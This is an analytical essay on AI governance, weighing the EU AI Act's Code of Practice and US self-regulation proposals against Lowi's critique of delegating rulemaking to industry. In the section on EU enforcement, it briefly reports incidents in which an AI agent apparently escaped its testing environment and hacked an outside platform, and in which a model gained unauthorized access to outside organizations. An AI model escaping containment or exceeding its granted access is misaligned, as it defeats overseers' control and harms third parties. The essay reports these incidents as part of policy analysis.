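The clause on discrimination shows how hard it is to measure the companies' influence. The second draft, of December 2024, included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers would have to assess and mitigate. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states arguing that it should become an optional risk, and according to the investigation, they used identical wording. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". Providers would need to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

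Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including people who had helped to shape the Act (Fortune, 2025), wrote an angry letter to the Commission. They said the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed" (ANSA, 2025). Lowi had warned that legislators would lose control of a law in this way. But the legislators had also left the type and nature of the systemic risks to be settled in the code.

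The final code names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which would cover discrimination. They therefore have to consider it in some form, and their own analysis determines whether they must act on it.

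The documents show that two companies asked for a change and the chairs then made it. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated or worked from a common text. None of this proves that the chairs made the change because the companies asked. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants, so the chairs might have made the same change without any lobbying. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions harm to fundamental rights. The Act could support either choice, and Lowi would have blamed the legislators for that.

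Other changes also favored the companies. The second draft would have required providers to check third-party datasets for copyright problems, while the third asked them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Several such changes make it more likely that lobbying mattered, but the investigators were looking for cases in which companies got what they wanted. Companies had also resisted evaluation by outsiders, but the third draft still required it. The final code kept the requirement with exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

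A proper test would record every request from every kind of participant, including those the chairs refused, as Yackee and her colleagues did with comments on American rules. It would still be hard to learn the chairs' reasons, because they signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from revealing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

### Objections from companies and a legal scholar

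Google saw the process very differently from the campaigners, and complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were indeed fewer than a tenth of the approved organizations, but they had regular workshops with the people writing the text, so the complaint was weak as a claim about access.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". When the final text came out, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected that it still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. These complaints are some evidence against the idea that industry wrote the code, although lobbyists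 also complain about texts they have done much to soften.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers criticized the third draft on other grounds in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He objected that academics, many without legal expertise or experience of setting technical standards, were leading the drafting under almost no procedural rules and without input from Parliament. He also thought they had added duties that the Act does not contain. For example, the Act requires providers to test their models but does not require an independent outside assessment before release.

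Ebers overstated Parliament's absence. The Commission's timeline shows that Parliament invited the AI Office and the chairs to a meeting in December 2024. Parliament could give them its views but not amend the text. Ebers also expected the Commission to approve the code by a formal act that would create a presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus has since ruled out both. His point about procedure still holds, and it is closer to Lowi's argument than the campaigners' complaint about access is. It would apply even if the chairs had never spoken to a company, because thirteen disinterested professors would still have decided what a vague law meant.

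*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) provides some evidence of how much the code demanded of companies. Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the third draft's safety and security measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as their safety policies and reports on individual models. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

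This makes it harder to argue that the safety measures were alien to the industry. The chairs may have taken the better companies' practices and asked every company to adopt them or, less flatteringly, they may have written down what the companies were already willing to do. Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether any company would comply with the code, and a passage in a safety policy does not prove that the company follows it. Responsible Care showed that a list of good practices may achieve little without outside checks.

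### Approval, signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an "adequate voluntary tool". The Commission and the AI Board assessed it as adequate on August 1, 2025, three weeks after its publication. The speed suggests that officials had raised their main objections earlier, while the chairs were still drafting. If so, officials influenced the code, but in conversations that outsiders could not follow.

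Twenty-six companies signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. It had described an earlier draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper.

Providers had leverage during the drafting because they could refuse to sign. One civil society representative told the Corporate Europe Observatory investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, and that officials therefore wanted to give them enough to secure their signatures. Lowi described this kind of bargaining, but the companies had less leverage than an industry facing no law at all, because the Act would impose the same duties on them whether or not they signed.

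The Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported the change on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) describes them from the perspective of a lawyer who represents providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty recipients, with questions about safety, copyright and transparency.

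According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, a company that has not signed must comply with the Act but not with the chapters. If the AI Office measures every provider against them anyway, the code will in practice have some of the general validity that the Omnibus took away.

The first serious test concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient and asked for more. Legal experts disagree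 about whether the Act covers the incidents.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also covers an open letter in which three advocacy groups, supported by two members of Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

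These powers are the code's clearest departure from the pattern Lowi described. A public agency enforces duties that a legislature enacted, and it has already refused to rely on two leading companies' own accounts of what happened. Responsible Care had nothing comparable, and the 1933 poultry code gave the industry's own committee a say over who could supervise it.

The delegation fits Lowi's pattern much better, and it continued after the code was written. Signatories promise to define who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, to give those people enough resources and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these promises, with a detailed checklist for the first. Lowi wanted agencies to publish their interpretations early, so he would probably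 have preferred this report to none. But a provider now has to read a statute, a code and a report to learn what the law requires, and Parliament voted only on the statute.

The most important gap is still the one in Article 55. Under the final code, each signatory sets its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable and must justify them to the AI Office. The AI Office can reject a weak justification, but neither the Act nor the code specifies how much risk is acceptable.

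## Voluntary pledges and a proposed self-regulatory body in the United States

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Federal attempts to set common safety rules for AI companies have relied mostly on the companies' promises to the White House. In 2026 some officials and executives proposed a private body that would write binding rules under a federal agency's supervision. Lowi's argument applies more directly to that proposal than to the promises, which bind only the companies that make them.

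### The 2023 commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and report publicly on what models can do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. They said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

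Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each worded from the original text. The promise to study risks to society, for example, became four questions, including whether the company took steps to protect children. For each of the 16 companies, the researchers looked for documents the company itself had released by the end of 2024. They gave a point for each question where these documents were enough to show that the company had kept its promise.

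The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. They averaged 17 percent on this measure, and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to describe their defenses against theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. A point is weak evidence too, because it depends on the company's own account. King and Lenox could check chemical companies against emissions data reported to the government, but Wang and colleagues had no similar data. They also could not tell whether the companies would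 have done the same things without the promises.

The study is more convincing about how the White House designed the commitments. Many were so vague that the researchers had to invent their own criteria for judging whether companies had kept them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's best. Read literally, the commitments required very little of a company that never built a stronger model. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check whether the company has kept them.

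### The accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its most advanced models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

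This is stricter than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which began without outside inspection. But according to Mascellino, the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

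On December 3 the White House announced deadlines. The six companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors will check are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has broken its promise, but the companies still face no legal penalty for doing so.

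Such a pledge does not legally delegate public authority. Congress gave the signatories no power, and a company that didn't sign owes nothing under the accord. Unlike the industry codes of 1933, a pledge cannot exempt companies from the antitrust laws. This could matter because the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk an antitrust suit. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, considers antitrust the main legal limit on self-regulation in AI.

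Lowi's concern about official recognition is more relevant. The accord mentions that its measures might become laws or regulations. If that happens, Congress or an agency may start from standards that six companies wrote for themselves, and everyone else will be commenting on a text the president has already approved.

Without a statute, officials are also free to bargain. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, forcing the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The government evidently had power over the companies, but if officials were improvising, as Thomas believes, outsiders had no rule for judging the restrictions or the decision to lift them. Lowi would probably have objected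 to those negotiations more than to the accord.

### The proposal for a FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that regulates securities brokers in the United States. It writes rules for its more than 3,200 member firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Congress has set up similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

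Mark Thomas, a recent law graduate who had worked at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA-like self-regulatory body for AI in April 2026. Google published a plan with the same structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea in July and wanted the body operating by the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) also names Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter. In early September the administration was still "reportedly considering" the idea, according to Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The accord at the end of that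 month left the companies to police themselves.

Thomas has described in detail how such a body could work. Any developer with a model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train would have to join. Only a handful of models met that threshold in July. The supervising agency would adjust the threshold, because established companies would be tempted to set it to their advantage. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

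Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three; FINRA has twelve independent governors and ten from industry. The member companies would elect the industry governors. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this procedure would also let the industry keep out people it considered hostile, as the poultry code's industry committee could.

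Thomas would build the supervising agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department. The agency would approve or send back each of the body's rules and hear appeals against penalties. It could also set a deadline for a rule on a particular subject, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. The body's own staff would audit the companies and test models before deployment, including models that a company used only internally. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for this. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets ordinary agencies pay.

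Thomas considers it an advantage that the president could not remove the governors. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board may protect AI rules from sudden political changes. Lowi would have seen this as a serious drawback. A president elected on a promise of stricter rules would inherit governors with terms of more than four years, and would have to work through the supervising agency to overcome their resistance.

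The larger problem for Lowi would have been that Thomas specifies who would write the rules but proposes no statutory standard for how much risk is acceptable, a question the EU's Act also left open. Thomas also suggests that the president could start without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would exempt them from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that met the new body's standards. By Thomas's account, the first members would gain an advantage in "setting norms likely to persist through formal recognition". Congress would then be ratifying an arrangement that the companies and the executive branch had already made, which is close to what Lowi described.

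### The case for private rules

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo (2025) defend a looser arrangement, in which companies choose whether to adopt standards that industry, academics and civil society develop together. They call this a "second-best" solution. The best one would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but they argue that no real institution can be all of these, because democratic procedures take time and the people with the most expertise often have interests of their own. They would therefore compare private standards with regulation as governments actually practice it. Private standards draw on the knowledge of people who work with the technology, can change quickly, and can spread across borders without a treaty. They concede that such standards are not binding, may lack democratic legitimacy and are open to industry capture,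 but think good design can reduce these problems.

They point to the success of standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. But the market gives companies much less reason to run safety tests than to follow networking standards. A company that ignores a networking standard soon finds that its products don't work with anyone else's, while skipping a safety test may save it money and do it no harm for years.

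Dean Ball, a policy researcher, tries to supply that reason. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be optional, but a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Competition among the certifiers might reveal better ways of checking safety, but it might also reward lenient certifiers, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

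The protection from lawsuits affects people outside the agreement. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could not sue the developer for failing to prevent the misuse, even though the victim had no say in the choice of certifier or its standards. Courts ordinarily decide whether a company took reasonable care, but under Ball's plan a private body would make much of that judgment beforehand.

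Supporters of private rules also argue that Congress is unlikely to offer anything better. Gavoor predicts that self-regulation will become a main form of AI governance in the United States because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same high salaries, industry funding and freedom from slow procedures, but says it never has. Lowi thought delegation helped legislators avoid decisions, so Congress's reluctance would not have persuaded him to delegate more. If Congress won't act, however, Lowi's remedy is unavailable and the choice is between private rules and no rules.

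Hoefer's version would address some of Lowi's objections. A private body could test models and recommend action, but a federal agency would make the final decision on whether a company may release one. Any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, as Lowi had proposed for federal programs generally. Hoefer also warns that capture is a particular danger in AI because a body for the most advanced developers might begin with only a handful of members.

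### What the courts require

The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional principle that the government may not give a private body unsupervised public authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces its basic outline to two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules might have interests opposed to those of the competitors they regulated.

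Congress then amended the law to let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how closely a public body must review a private body's work. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private company to help run a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The company projects the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses these projections to set what carriers must pay. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, and that this approval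 was enough "regardless of how freely given".

Suppose Congress created an AI body to write "reasonable" safety rules, and the body proposed forty rules and the supervising agency approved them all unchanged. Under *Consumers' Research*, the private nondelegation doctrine would probably not block this, because the agency could have refused. A court would separately ask whether Congress had given an "intelligible principle", but the Supreme Court has applied that test loosely and once upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices.

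Lowi would have objected to both parts of that answer. An agency with no definition of "reasonable" has no public ground for rejecting a rule, so its approval shows citizens only that officials and companies agreed. The Court in *Schechter* had discounted the president's approval of the codes for a similar reason. The body may have dropped any rule it expected the agency to reject, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that the agency is passive. But the body would have dropped those rules before publication, when outsiders could not follow the process.

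Courts are more divided about private enforcement, and the leading dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

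The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about the Authority's investigations and penalties. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority enforces the law without adequate supervision. The Authority can investigate, fine and sue people without asking the FTC, and a penalty normally takes effect before the FTC reviews it. The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, reasoning that people can appeal penalties to the FTC and that the FTC could make rules requiring the Authority to get its permission first. The losing parties in both cases asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and their petitions were pending on September 8, 2026.

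Thomas's design would probably be upheld under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. It might also satisfy the Fifth Circuit, because the supervising agency could enforce the rules itself. But the Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the horseracing body partly because the SEC can remove FINRA's directors, and Thomas would let only the board remove its members.

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the conservative Washington Legal Foundation, objects more broadly that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant federal power to take office through an official process, usually nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's governors are not appointed this way. A horseracing case listed by the Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's docket, raises the same question. On December 3, Berry (2026) was still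 making the argument for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. If the Court accepted this argument, voters could more easily see who was responsible for an AI body, but the body's governors would lose the independence from politics that Thomas values. Congress could still leave the body's rules undefined.

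According to another Cato Institute essay, the supervision needed to make self-regulation constitutional may defeat its purpose. Courts want close supervision of a private body that can keep a company out of the market, but supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Securities regulation developed this way. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a "shotgun" behind the door. After gaps emerged in the exchanges' performance, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over their rules and penalties in 1975.

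The essay recommends several specialized private bodies instead of one, each supervised by an agency that already has expertise in its subject, such as cybersecurity or biology. The private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, while a public agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a model. This would limit private power over companies, but it would satisfy Lowi only if Congress also defined for the agencies when a model is too dangerous to release.

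### A binding law with an industry author

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called for Congress to pass a law requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

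Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is plausible, because a large company like Anthropic could more easily pay for evaluators and withstand delays than a small competitor could, and a company that proposes a law has presumably considered how the law would affect it. But a company's interest in the rules does not show that they would be bad for the public, and the plan would restrict Anthropic too.

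Lowi would have judged the plan mostly by what Congress wrote into it. A 90-day waiting period is a clear rule, and legislators would have to vote for it publicly, whoever had suggested it. A power to block "risky" training is much less clear. If Congress did not define the risk, an agency would have to, and it would probably ask the companies that build the models for help.
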